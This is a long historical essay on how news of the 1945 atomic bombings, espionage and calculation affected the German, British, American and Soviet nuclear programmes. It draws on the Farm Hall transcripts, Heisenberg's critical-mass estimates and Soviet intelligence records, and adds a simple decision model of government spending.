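# How much knowing that a nuclear weapon was possible sped up rival weapons programmes

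## What the news that a weapon works tells a rival

Between 1945 and 1964 five states built fission bombs, which get their energy from splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. The United States tested the first one in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped others on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China followed. All five later built hydrogen bombs, which also use the fusion of light nuclei and can be far more powerful.

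The Americans had to commit themselves without knowing whether a bomb would work. Hiroshima removed that doubt for every other government in August 1945. It was an existence proof, meaning a demonstration, seen or credibly reported, that something can be done, whether or not it shows how. It gave other governments feasibility knowledge, the knowledge that a weapon can be built, but not the method. It is hard to establish how far this knowledge alone shortened the later programmes, mostly because other influences came with it. The bombing also showed that a possible enemy had the weapon and would use it. Six days later the US government released an official technical history of the project, the Smyth Report. The Soviet Union also had spies in the American project. Any of these could have prompted a minister to ask for more money for nuclear research in September 1945.

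The dates alone do not settle the matter. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), which the philosopher Toby Ord wrote with artificial intelligence and other new technologies in mind, lists them together. The table adds how many years each state took after the first American success.

| | US | USSR | UK | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
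| Years after the US | – | 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| First hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Years after the US | – | 1 or 3 | 5 | 16 | 15 |

The Soviet Union has two dates because its 1953 test used fusion but drew most of its energy from fission. All four followers learned in the same week that a fission bomb was feasible, so this knowledge cannot explain why one of them needed four years and another nineteen. It may still have shortened each programme. The time saved is the difference between the actual date of success and the estimated date without a given kind of knowledge.

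### The physics, and where the money went

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes, on average, more than one other, the reaction grows exponentially. Once the news of fission was out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently worked out the possibility of such a chain reaction, all within about a week. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements in the spring of 1939. On 29 April 1939, more than six years before Hiroshima, the *New York Times* carried an article on the possibility of large fission explosions.

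The obstacle was obtaining the material for a bomb. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and differs in mass by only a little over one per cent. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the project, nobody had a proven way to separate the two in quantity when the work began. The other option was a bomb made from plutonium, an element that forms after uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Separating plutonium from uranium chemically is much easier than separating the two kinds of uranium, but a plutonium bomb is harder to design.

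American spending reflected these difficulties. By Ord's figures, the programme cost $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945. The site at Oak Ridge, which existed mainly to separate uranium, took about 60 per cent, and the plutonium plant at Hanford took 20 per cent. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. These shares show that most of the effort went into factories, though Ord points out that they understate the difficulty of the scientific work, because scientists of the necessary quality were scarcer than money.

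In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Knowing the idea would then be enough to make a weapon, so its spread would be a catastrophe. Real governments that learned the idea, or learned for certain that it worked, still had to build the plants and produce the uranium or plutonium, though certainty could lead them to start construction sooner.

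A state needed fission bombs before it could build a hydrogen bomb, because a fission explosion sets off the fusion. Much of the remaining work was finding a design that would work. Calculations in 1950 predicted that the first American concept, the classical Super, would fail. The successful design, the two-stage hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite a separate stage containing fusion fuel. One would expect knowing that the weapon was possible to help a rival more with the hydrogen bomb than with the fission bomb, because finding a design was a larger part of the work. The later cases can test this prediction.

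### What an observer can infer from an explosion

Governments watching from outside in August 1945 could infer more than that the weapon worked. The Americans had built a usable bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and mostly during wartime, so one large industrial economy could afford the work. The size of the explosion was now public too, and even insiders had misjudged it. In July 1941 a British scientific committee known as MAUD had predicted an explosion equal to about 3,600 tons of TNT, but the Hiroshima bomb produced roughly 13,000.

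Experts' early estimates of the scale of the undertaking differed by orders of magnitude, so a government in 1941 could have used them to defend almost any decision. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that a bomb would need tens of tons of uranium-235. Less than a year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, put the amount at "something like a pound or two". Niels Bohr thought the job impossible without turning the United States into "one huge factory". The MAUD committee expected a plant able to supply ten uranium bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much.

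Ord argues that the feasibility of atomic weapons was one of the most important secrets of the war, although it amounts to "just a single bit of information". He compares a government deciding how much to spend on a bomb to a bidder in an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays its bid and only the winner gets anything. If the government spends too little, or the weapon is impossible, it loses the money and gets no bomb. Once a bomb has exploded, the government knows that spending enough will produce one.

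Ord finds the effect in the Soviet programme, which expanded in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima. The 1942 expansion is an awkward example because no bomb existed yet. Soviet intelligence had learned that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on one. This was some evidence that a bomb could be built, since three capable countries thought it worth trying, but it was equally a reason for alarm.

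Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, provides more general terms. He separates data hazards, where specific data such as a weapon blueprint is dangerous, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without detailed specifications. A "suitably prepared developer" may need only the idea and can work out the rest. Bostrom includes under idea hazards the remark that "the mere demonstration that something (such as a nuclear bomb) is possible" can make it more likely that somebody repeats the achievement. This category does not quite fit the nuclear case, because the idea of a fission bomb had been public since 1939 and Hiroshima confirmed that it worked. Bostrom does not estimate the size of the effect, since his paper aims to list harms, not measure them.

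His category of attention hazard, which covers the harm done by drawing notice to ideas or data that are already available, fits some of the history better. American physicists published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in 1940. According to Ord, Soviet physicists made use of the article only about three years later, when espionage had brought plutonium to their notice. They could have read it earlier but had no reason to pick it out. Hiroshima must have similarly drawn attention to a great deal of published nuclear physics, even among readers who had never doubted that a bomb could be built.

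An older and stronger statement of the case for feasibility knowledge comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he called the existence of atomic explosives the "largest single item of information" that could be made public about them. He thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way" to it, though the fifty per cent is a figure of speech. He concluded that the United States might have kept only one secret, that the bomb could be built, and had given it away without hesitation. Wiener also expected that, once the world knew, building a bomb would take "merely a few years anywhere in the world". France took fifteen years after 1945 and China nineteen. The count should arguably start when each state decided to build a bomb, and the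 People's Republic of China did not exist until 1949. But if a late decision explains the long delay, the news of 1945 was not enough to produce an early one.

Some of the scientists who built the bomb had made a similar argument when it could still have affected policy. In *The Franck Report* of 11 June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned the US government that an arms race would begin no later than "the morning after our first demonstration". If international control was unlikely, they thought, the country would do better to delay that demonstration. Other nations would then enter the race reluctantly, "on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that the "thing does work". They expected rivals to need three or four years after a demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

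The first Soviet test, in 1949, came four years after Hiroshima, which makes the forecast look accurate. But we can't work out from this how much time the news saved, because Franck and colleagues did not estimate how long the same rivals would have taken without knowing that a bomb would work, and made no allowance for spies. Elsewhere in the document, they wrote that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, whatever anyone did to hide them. Together, the two passages suggest that they thought postponing a demonstration would delay rivals, though probably not by much.

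### Belief, value and cost

A small model helps to keep these influences apart. Suppose that a government funds a weapon programme when

pV > C

where p is its belief, from 0 to 1, that the weapon is feasible, V is what the weapon would be worth to it, and C is what the programme would cost. Let V = 10 and C = 4. A government with p = 0.3 expects a return of 3 on an outlay of 4 and declines. An existence proof raises p to 1. The expected return is now 10, and the government goes ahead, although nobody has told it anything about the method.

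A government funds the programme if it puts the probability of success, p, above C/V, which is 0.4 in this example. A government that had put it at 0.6 would have funded the programme before the news arrived, so the news would not change its decision. The news changes the decision only of governments that were interested but too doubtful to pay. Opinion within each government before August 1945 therefore matters as much as its reaction to the bomb.

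Two other influences can tip the same decision. The threat effect, the speed-up that comes from fearing a rival's weapon, raises V. If p stays at 0.3 but fear raises V from 10 to 14, the expected return becomes 4.2 and the programme goes ahead. Design information mainly lowers C. It includes any detail of how a weapon is built, whether stolen, published, given by an ally or inferred from the debris of a test. If stolen plans cut C from 4 to 2.5, a government with p = 0.3 and V = 10 will also go ahead. In all three cases, an outside observer would see the same thing, a programme that began after the news.

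The American programme shows how far a government can go without an existence proof. It spent about $15 million in its first three years of official support, and more than a hundred times that sum in the three years after September 1942. The increase followed the MAUD report, a work of theory and laboratory measurement that the physicists Mark Oliphant and Ernest Lawrence pressed on officials in Washington. Calculation had raised p, and fear kept V high. Franck and colleagues wrote that American scientists had taken the initiative mainly because they knew German scientists were working on the weapon. They also observed that Germany had apparently not got nearly as far, so evidently even a small threat can have a large effect.

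The model simplifies in at least two ways that matter later. First, real governments choose how much to spend as well as whether to spend. A government with p = 0.6 might pay for a laboratory but wait until p reaches 1 to pay for factories. The existence proof would then speed up a programme that had already started, which is closer to Ord's auction. Second, the model treats the cost as fixed, but the news of 1945 included information about cost. The true American bill of nearly $2 billion was discouraging to a government that had believed something like the MAUD figure. If V = 10 and the government revises C from 4 to 12, even certain success does not justify the spending.

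### Carrying on after failures

Knowing that a weapon is feasible can also help a programme that has already begun, by changing how its scientists interpret failure. Suppose a team has four candidate designs, all equally likely to work, and at most one does. The team initially puts the chance that one of them works at 1/2, so each design has a 1/8 chance. Two designs then fail. The remaining probabilities are 1/8 for each of the other two designs and 1/2 for none working, which add up to 3/4. The chance that the next design works is therefore 1/8 divided by 3/4, or 1/6.

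If the same team knows that a weapon has worked, and we assume for the moment that the working design must be one of the four, it can rule out the possibility that none of them works. Each design then starts with a probability of 1/4. After two fail, the next has a 1/2 chance of working.

| Designs that have failed | Doubtful team: belief that any design works | Doubtful team: chance for the next design | Informed team: chance for the next design |
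|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

The doubtful team sees every failure as a sign that the project may be hopeless, while the informed team sees it as a step towards the answer. If the earlier figures apply (V = 10, with the cost of finishing still at 4), the doubtful team begins work because 0.5 × 10 is more than 4. It continues after one failure but loses its funding after the second, when its belief that the weapon is possible has fallen to 1/3. The informed team keeps its funding and succeeds by the fourth attempt at the latest. Wiener made much the same point by analogy with codebreaking, where the most important thing to know is that the message is not gibberish.

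News that a weapon works does not reveal which design works. After two of the four designs have failed, both teams have the same two left, and the informed team has no better grounds for choosing between them. The news also doesn't guarantee that a working design is on the list. If the informed team thinks at the outset that there is a 60 per cent chance that one is, the probability that the third design works after two failures is about 0.21, rather than 1/2. The benefit then comes later, when all four designs have failed and the team knows that it has overlooked something and looks for a fifth.

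Ord describes an episode in which Soviet physicists seem to have solved a reactor problem because they learned that it could be solved. In 1940 they concluded that a reactor would need uranium enriched in uranium-235, which put it out of their reach, but they had considered only one way of arranging the materials. In 1943 espionage revealed that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists reopened the question and, in Ord's account, found the missing idea almost at once. On this account, the useful part of the intelligence was the knowledge that one component of the programme, a natural-uranium reactor, was feasible. However, the physicists were reading other stolen material in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much this knowledge contributed.

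German physicists wrongly measured the properties of graphite, one of the materials that make a reactor possible, and ruled it out. British physicists made the same mistake and were later corrected by the Americans, but nobody corrected the Germans, who depended on scarce heavy water for the rest of the war. News that someone had a working reactor might have led them to recheck their measurements, but it would not have shown which one was wrong.

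### What to establish in each case

For each programme, one has to find out what its scientists and government knew, when and from which source they learned it, what they did next, and what they would have done without that knowledge. The source matters because some sources convey more than the fact that a bomb works. A physicist might learn this from a newspaper, a stolen document or a colleague back from Los Alamos, but the colleague would also bring tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people pass on by working together. The date matters because a government that raised its spending in July 1945 cannot have been reacting to Hiroshima.

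A change of policy is also weaker evidence than it may seem that the news sped up a programme. Suppose a programme needs five years to design a bomb and eight to produce the plutonium, and does both at once. Knowing that a bomb is feasible could take two years off the design work without changing the date of the first test, because the plutonium would still take eight years. But if the news persuaded the government to start building the reactor two years sooner, the test would come two years sooner. Minutes and budgets may record that the news impressed ministers without showing whether it got them a bomb any earlier.

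We can only estimate what the programme would have done without the news. Plans and forecasts from before the news are the best guide where they survive. Participants' recollections help less, because people who have succeeded tend to remember having been confident. The German physicists whom the British were holding in a country house in August 1945 come close to providing a useful test, which would need competent physicists who had only the bare news, without stolen documents or the Smyth Report, and a written record of their conversation.

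## Germany: what its physicists worked out after hearing of Hiroshima

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Most of the ten had worked on the German uranium project. Otto Hahn had discovered fission. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, was the project's leading theorist, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was his younger colleague and friend. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, had overseen work on enriching uranium and producing heavy water, according to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024). The scientists had no spies in the American project and believed they were ahead of it. On the evening of 6 August 1945 they learned that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. Their conclusions over the next eight days depended a good deal on what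 they had already believed.

### Why Germany did not try to build a bomb during the war

The German Army drafted Heisenberg and other physicists a few weeks after the war began, to find out whether fission had a military use. Heisenberg answered in a two-part report, finished in December 1939 and February 1940. It said that uranium would explode only if it were almost pure uranium-235, but would then be several powers of ten more powerful than the strongest existing explosives (quoted in Meyer and Schwarz, 2015, *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military*). On 26 February 1942 he again told senior officials about uranium-235, saying that the pure material would have "unimaginable force" and was very hard to obtain (Heisenberg, *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*). He added that a working reactor would produce plutonium, which would very probably serve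 just as well.

Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist, had told the government that a bomb was possible in principle. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, writes that by 1941 Heisenberg thought either route would take many years. He considered a bomb beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' means too. In June 1942 the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build one with the resources at hand, according to the introduction to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, an online edition of part of the British record. Speer supported a small reactor project instead.

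At Farm Hall the scientists discussed why nobody had asked for more resources. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to recommend employing 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, who had worked on isotope separation, thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off". Ord's comparison with an auction in which losers also pay fits this well, except that here the advisers expected to be punished personally. The state did finance other large weapons projects, and Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist, reminded his colleagues that thousands had worked on the V-1 and V-2. He also complained that officials only wanted immediate results.

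Historians disagree about how much of Germany's failure to build a bomb can be explained by a missing calculation of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction can sustain itself. A critical mass of kilograms would require an enormous but conceivable separation plant, while one of tonnes would put the bomb out of reach. Rudolf Peierls, whose own estimate had started the British programme, believed that the Germans overestimated the difficulties because they "never made a careful estimate of the critical size" (quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age*, 2020).

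In 1998 the historian Paul Lawrence Rose went further and traced a basic misunderstanding to Heisenberg's first wartime report. Meyer and Schwarz went through the equations and concluded that Rose had misread one of them. Heisenberg was comparing the neutrons that escape from a lump of uranium with those supplied by an outside source, but Rose took the second quantity to be the neutrons produced inside the lump. In their view, the report contains everything needed to calculate a rough critical mass. They concede that Heisenberg did not calculate one. He discussed explosives on only two of the report's 41 pages. However, an anonymous report to the Army in early 1942 gave a critical mass of between 10 and 100 kilograms.

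That document weakens the case that a wrong figure for the critical mass stopped the German bomb, because somebody in the project already had the right order of magnitude when officials decided against a large programme. Reed (2025), in a review of *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, thinks that a German bomb was impossible in any case and that the argument over the critical mass is therefore largely pointless. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, find that Germany did no work on a bomb or on plutonium, and that its experimental reactors were all too small to sustain a chain reaction. If they are right, Germany had no weapon programme in August 1945 for the news to speed up, only a group of people who understood the subject.

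### The evening of 6 August

Shortly before dinner Major Rittner, the British officer in charge, told Hahn that the BBC had announced the dropping of an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others. Heisenberg asked whether anybody had used the word uranium. When told that nobody had, he replied that it then had nothing to do with atoms, and suggested that some dilettante in America had bluffed the authorities. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) prints the exchange, in which Hahn says that he will also bet on a bluff.

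Heisenberg had some reason to be sceptical. In May he had asked Samuel Goudsmit, an old friend and the scientific head of the American mission investigating German nuclear work, whether the Americans had attempted anything similar. Goudsmit said that they had had more important things to do. Heisenberg also told his colleagues that in 1944 a man from the Foreign Office had passed on an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and asked whether this was possible. He said he had answered no "with complete conviction". Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that in another telling Heisenberg's answer was "absolutely possible". In either version, the warning did not prompt him to do any calculations, and people learn that a weapon is feasible from a report that it exists only if they believe the report.

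The official announcement at nine o'clock convinced them, and they began at once to discuss how the Americans had done it. Harteck proposed enormous numbers of mass spectrographs, instruments that sort atoms by mass. Karl Wirtz, another member of the project, had already offered to bet on diffusion. The Americans had built plants of both kinds, and by Ord's figures each kind took about a quarter of their budget. The Germans already knew both methods but had not seriously considered using either on such a scale. Wirtz remarked that they had one man on the work where the Americans might have had ten thousand.

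Later that evening Hahn asked Heisenberg how such a bomb worked. Heisenberg correctly explained that only fast neutrons would work, because with slow ones the material would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. He was less sure how much material was needed. "Quite honestly I have never worked it out," he said, because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. He then estimated the amount on the spot. A useful explosion needs about 80 successive doublings of the number of neutrons, so he calculated how far a neutron would wander in 80 collisions and used that distance as the radius of the lump of uranium, which gave a mass of about a ton.

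Bernstein and Cassidy find two mistakes in Heisenberg's estimate. He got the arithmetic wrong, since his own figures give 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry. The more serious mistake was that he calculated the wrong quantity. The critical mass is the amount above which the material produces neutrons faster than it loses them through its surface, and the reaction can grow even though many neutrons escape.

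Heisenberg could have caught the error using figures from the same conversation. He had just taken up Harteck's idea and supposed that the Americans had a hundred thousand spectrographs, each producing a milligram a day. That would yield 100 grams a day, or something over 30 kilograms a year, so a ton would take 27 years. Once he accepted that the bomb was real, he could infer that either the production figure or the estimate of a ton was badly wrong. Without the explosion, he would have taken the two numbers as confirming his opinion that the project was hopeless.

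### What they heard, and the lecture of 14 August

The internees learned more than the fact that a bomb had worked. By the end of the first evening they knew that it was made of uranium and had exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of ordinary explosive. They also had a figure for the cost, £500 million, and figures for the workforce that ranged from 56,000 to 180,000. Uranium and a workforce of that size suggested isotope separation. They also learned from the figures what a successful programme cost, and their own advice to the government had depended on that question.

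On 7 August the physicists spent most of the morning reading newspapers, and at six in the evening they listened to a broadcast by Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project. Weizsäcker read that the Allies could not yet control the energy and wrongly inferred that they had no reactor. He expected the German reactor work to keep its value, and Heisenberg thought there might be money in it. The Americans had had a working reactor since December 1942, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August contained plutonium from much larger ones.

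The press was publishing a good deal of physics by the following week. *Story of Scientists' Great Achievement*, a New Zealand newspaper article of 13 August in the archive Papers Past, summarises a report on how researchers had predicted and then confirmed the special behaviour of uranium-235. The internees are unlikely to have seen that paper, but it shows how quickly news reports were going beyond the fact that the bomb existed.

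On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow internees a lecture on the theory of the bomb. This time he compared how many neutrons are produced with how many escape, and obtained a critical mass in kilograms. A copy of the German text is in a file of correspondence with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about Heisenberg, catalogued in the Bodleian Libraries' *Heisenberg, Werner*.

| Date | Occasion | Uranium-235 needed |
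|---|---|---|
| Early 1942 | Anonymous report to the Army | 10 to 100 kg |
| June 1942 | Heisenberg's reply to Field Marshal Milch, as Milch recalled it | "About the size of a pineapple" |
| During the war | What Heisenberg used to tell Hahn, as Hahn recalled it | 50 kg |
| 6 August 1945, at dinner | Heisenberg, while he doubted the news | Tons |
| 6 August 1945, after the nine o'clock news | Heisenberg to Hahn | About a ton |
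| 14 August 1945 | Heisenberg's lecture | Kilograms |

Within eight days of hearing that a bomb had worked, Heisenberg corrected an error that had lasted through five years of official research. Meyer and Schwarz observe that the calculation required only classical mathematics that he had learned as a student. He had seen no reason to do it earlier because he thought that nobody could produce the material. This does not mean that the news saved five years, because he might have had the right answer within a week if a superior had asked him in 1940 for a lecture on the critical mass.

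The internees also built nothing. They had no laboratory, uranium or government, and we cannot infer from a theorist's week of work how many years a separation plant would have taken. Heisenberg thought that Soviet physicists could make a bomb too, since the whole problem was the method of separating isotopes. Although they knew a bomb was possible, Weizsäcker and Wirtz concluded the same night that the Russians would need at least ten years, over twice as long as Franck and colleagues had allowed.

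### How far to trust the transcripts

The British transcribed only what seemed useful for intelligence and reused the recording discs, so most of the record survives only in English translation. Wellerstein also sees some signs that the scientists knew about the microphones. They had reasons to shape the story for each other, too. By the first evening Weizsäcker was saying that they had not succeeded because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn answered that he did not believe it. Max von Laue, who was interned with them but had done no fission research, described in a 1959 letter how his colleagues, led by Weizsäcker, had put this version together over meals in the days after Hiroshima. He wrote that he had heard no mention of an ethical point of view.

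The motives matter less here than whether Heisenberg learned something between 6 and 14 August. Meyer and Schwarz think he did not. On their reading, he had known the right order of magnitude for the critical mass since at least 1942, and he quoted tonnes at dinner to hide German knowledge that he hoped to trade with the Allies. They take the ton he later gave Hahn to be a simplification for a chemist. If they are right, the lecture contained no new discovery, and the week is not evidence of how much it helps to know that a bomb is possible.

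This is hard to accept in full. A month earlier Heisenberg had laughed at the idea that the British might have installed microphones. He made his second estimate after the nine o'clock news, when there was no longer a bomb secret to sell. He could also have simplified an explanation for a chemist without being wrong by a factor of a hundred or so. Bernstein and Cassidy call such concealment absurd and see no convincing evidence that he had ever done the proper calculation, though they have to explain the kilogram figures of 1942.

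Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war and is sympathetic to him, suggests more simply that Heisenberg had forgotten the number, having only ever made rough estimates and then spent three years on reactors and other physics. Carl Meyer thought it impossible that a physicist could forget the order of magnitude of so fundamental a quantity. But a number is easier to forget if one has never derived it, and Gottstein's account fits both the 1942 report and the admission to Hahn. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, reached a compatible conclusion. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes him as arguing that Heisenberg "did not know critical information" and "could have derived the information if he had tried", which Bethe took as proof that Heisenberg had not been working on a bomb. The dispute is still open. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory,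 Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, maintains that neither side has adequately understood the first wartime report.

If Gottstein or Bernstein and Cassidy are right, knowing that a bomb was possible did affect theoretical work, mainly by making one physicist return to a problem he had put aside as useless.

### Britain and the United States: a calculation in place of a demonstration

In the spring of 1940, Peierls, a former student of Heisenberg's, and Otto Frisch were working in Britain on the question Heisenberg answered in August 1945, which was how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Nobody had yet exploded a bomb to prompt them. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they suggested that about one kilogram would be a suitable size. The figure was much too low, which made the project look easier than it was, but it was close enough to show that a bomb would not need tonnes. Unlike a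 demonstration, which proves that a weapon works, a calculation can be wrong by a large factor and still persuade a government if it errs on the encouraging side.

The MAUD committee took up the idea, and its 1941 report treated a bomb as something a country could build during the war. Britain sent a copy to Washington, where it had no effect at first. The United States had had an official uranium programme since Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but Ord describes the committee in charge as badly run and short of resources. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed the report without showing it to his scientists.

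Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to the US to find out why nobody had replied. After learning why, he took the British results directly to Ernest Lawrence, and the two men went on to argue in Washington for a large programme. At its peak, the programme employed about one in a thousand Americans. The report had not changed, but people who could act on it had now heard the argument from someone they were prepared to believe.

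According to Ord, the Americans spent two years without considering fast neutrons for a uranium bomb, until the British told them that a slow-neutron design would only fizzle and that fast neutrons would solve the problem. He thinks the Germans never considered fast neutrons either, but Heisenberg claimed at Farm Hall that he had always known they were necessary, and Meyer and Schwarz believe him. Whether or not the Germans missed the idea, the American case shows that a large and able group of physicists can overlook an idea for years when somebody elsewhere has already written it down.

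Germany's counterpart to the report in Briggs's files was a 1942 Army document. It put the critical mass in a range that should have made a bomb conceivable, but no German physicist used it to campaign for one. Bagge said at Farm Hall that one could not blame Speer, because "none of the scientists here forced the thing through". Even an advocate might not have been enough, since, as Weizsäcker pointed out, the Allies would have bombed the factories. The American government could plan for a longer war on safer ground. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the contrast between the two countries came from belief alone. The two cases do show that an argument can persuade a government to commit itself to a bomb, though the German government heard much the same argument and settled for a reactor.

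The Germans also had signs that their enemies took the bomb seriously. Heisenberg told his audience in February 1942 that American research appeared to be concentrating on isotope separation. British and American journals had stopped publishing on uranium fission, and in 1942 a Soviet physicist correctly concluded from this that work on a bomb was under way. Hahn also remarked on the silence, but later, at Farm Hall. In 1940 an acquaintance had written to Weizsäcker that he was separating isotopes with the American company General Electric. At dinner on 6 August 1945, Weizsäcker told the others that the man was not very good, but that the Americans' use of him "showed that they were working on it".

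## The Soviet fission bomb, 1942 to 1949

Georgi Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, also noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. The German invasion of June 1941 ended Soviet uranium research, as the institutes moved east and the physicists joined the army or took up urgent war work. According to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Flerov could not find a single new result on fission in American, British or German journals after the autumn of 1941. He concluded that all three countries were developing nuclear weapons. He wrote to leading physicists and officials, who mostly ignored him, and in mid-1942 he wrote to Stalin, warning that it would be a disaster if other countries had such a weapon first.

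Missing articles are evidence that somebody thinks a subject is worth hiding, but not that a bomb will work. Flerov was also wrong about Germany, which kept its uranium research secret but had settled for a small reactor project. He based his case to Stalin on the threat. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the secret police, drew the same conclusion as Flerov from the gaps in the journals, and asked Soviet intelligence officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the research was being done.

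Soviet scientists had cited foreign competition before. In July 1940 three members of the Academy of Sciences wrote to the government that Britain, the United States and Germany were "feverishly working" on nuclear energy and spending huge sums. This was an exaggeration, since the American programme was then a poorly funded committee. Shamberg writes that most Soviet physicists thought practical use of nuclear energy was 15 to 20 years away. He does not think Flerov's letter decided anything by itself, because by 1942 Stalin was also receiving reports from spies.

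### Good intelligence and a small laboratory

In September 1941 a Soviet agent in London reported that British officials had heard at a meeting that they could have a bomb in two years. Shamberg attributes this message to Donald Maclean of the Foreign Office. Soviet intelligence also obtained the MAUD report. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Holloway (1994) thinks in *Stalin and the bomb* that the report almost certainly came from John Cairncross. Maclean and Cairncross both belonged to the Cambridge Five, a ring of Soviet agents.

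Stalin did not believe the first intelligence reports. According to Shamberg, he thought such a powerful bomb was impossible and suspected an attempt to divert scarce resources from the war. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the secret reports with eventually overturning the assumption in Moscow that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

Even so, the government moved cautiously. On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. In February 1943 it put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge and gave him until 5 July to answer much the same question, which suggests that the government was still unsure. After more than a year of accurate intelligence, Moscow knew that its allies were trying to build a bomb but not whether they would succeed.

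Soviet spending was in keeping with this doubt. A status report of February 1943 in the Wilson Center's digital archive records that an installation for separating uranium, due by 1 January, existed only as a draft. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), an anniversary history from the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, lists 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles among the resources he started with. By the end of April 1944 the laboratory employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists. The American project employed about 125,000 at its peak that June.

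The war, as well as doubt, helps explain the difference. In the autumn of 1942 the country was fighting for survival, and even a government certain that a bomb would work might have postponed the factories. But the laboratory stayed small after the war had turned in Soviet favour. On 29 September 1944, Kurchatov wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the state of Soviet uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory". He had spent the previous month studying some 3,000 pages of new material on the work abroad. He told Beria that foreign countries had concentrated scientific and engineering resources on the problem on an unprecedented scale, while his own laboratory lacked raw materials and equipment. By then he had a great deal of design information, but he had not been given a large programme as a result.

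On 3 December 1944 the State Defence Committee made Beria responsible for uranium. Lev Ryabev, the last Soviet minister in charge of nuclear weapons production, later called this the turning point of the project. By spring 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had begun work on an industrial reactor to make plutonium. Some of the acceleration that historians date to Hiroshima therefore started several months earlier.

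### The reactor problem of 1943

The natural-uranium reactor is the clearest Soviet example of knowing that something was possible helping scientists, as opposed to ministers. Ord takes the episode from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. A reactor needs a moderator, a substance such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons down so that they split more nuclei. The Soviet physicists had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, which wastes too many neutrons. In 1943, after the spies' reports, they found the lattice, in which the uranium sits in separate lumps inside the moderator.

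Soviet sources suggest that the physicists had not given up on natural uranium as completely as this account implies. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote a summary of Kurchatov's review at a 1940 conference, in which he saw two possible routes: natural uranium with heavy water, and enriched uranium with ordinary water or perhaps carbon, of which graphite is a form. Shamberg cites a 1943 report by Kurchatov that lists the combinations under study when the war interrupted research in June 1941, including natural uranium with either heavy water or carbon.

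The Soviet physicists' mistake was therefore limited to graphite, which they thought would work only with enriched uranium, although they had measured its properties correctly. Natural uranium with heavy water looked promising on paper, but the Soviet Union had very little heavy water and no plant to make it. Graphite was obtainable, and the news from abroad gave them a reason to look at it again. This mattered because the first Soviet reactor used graphite.

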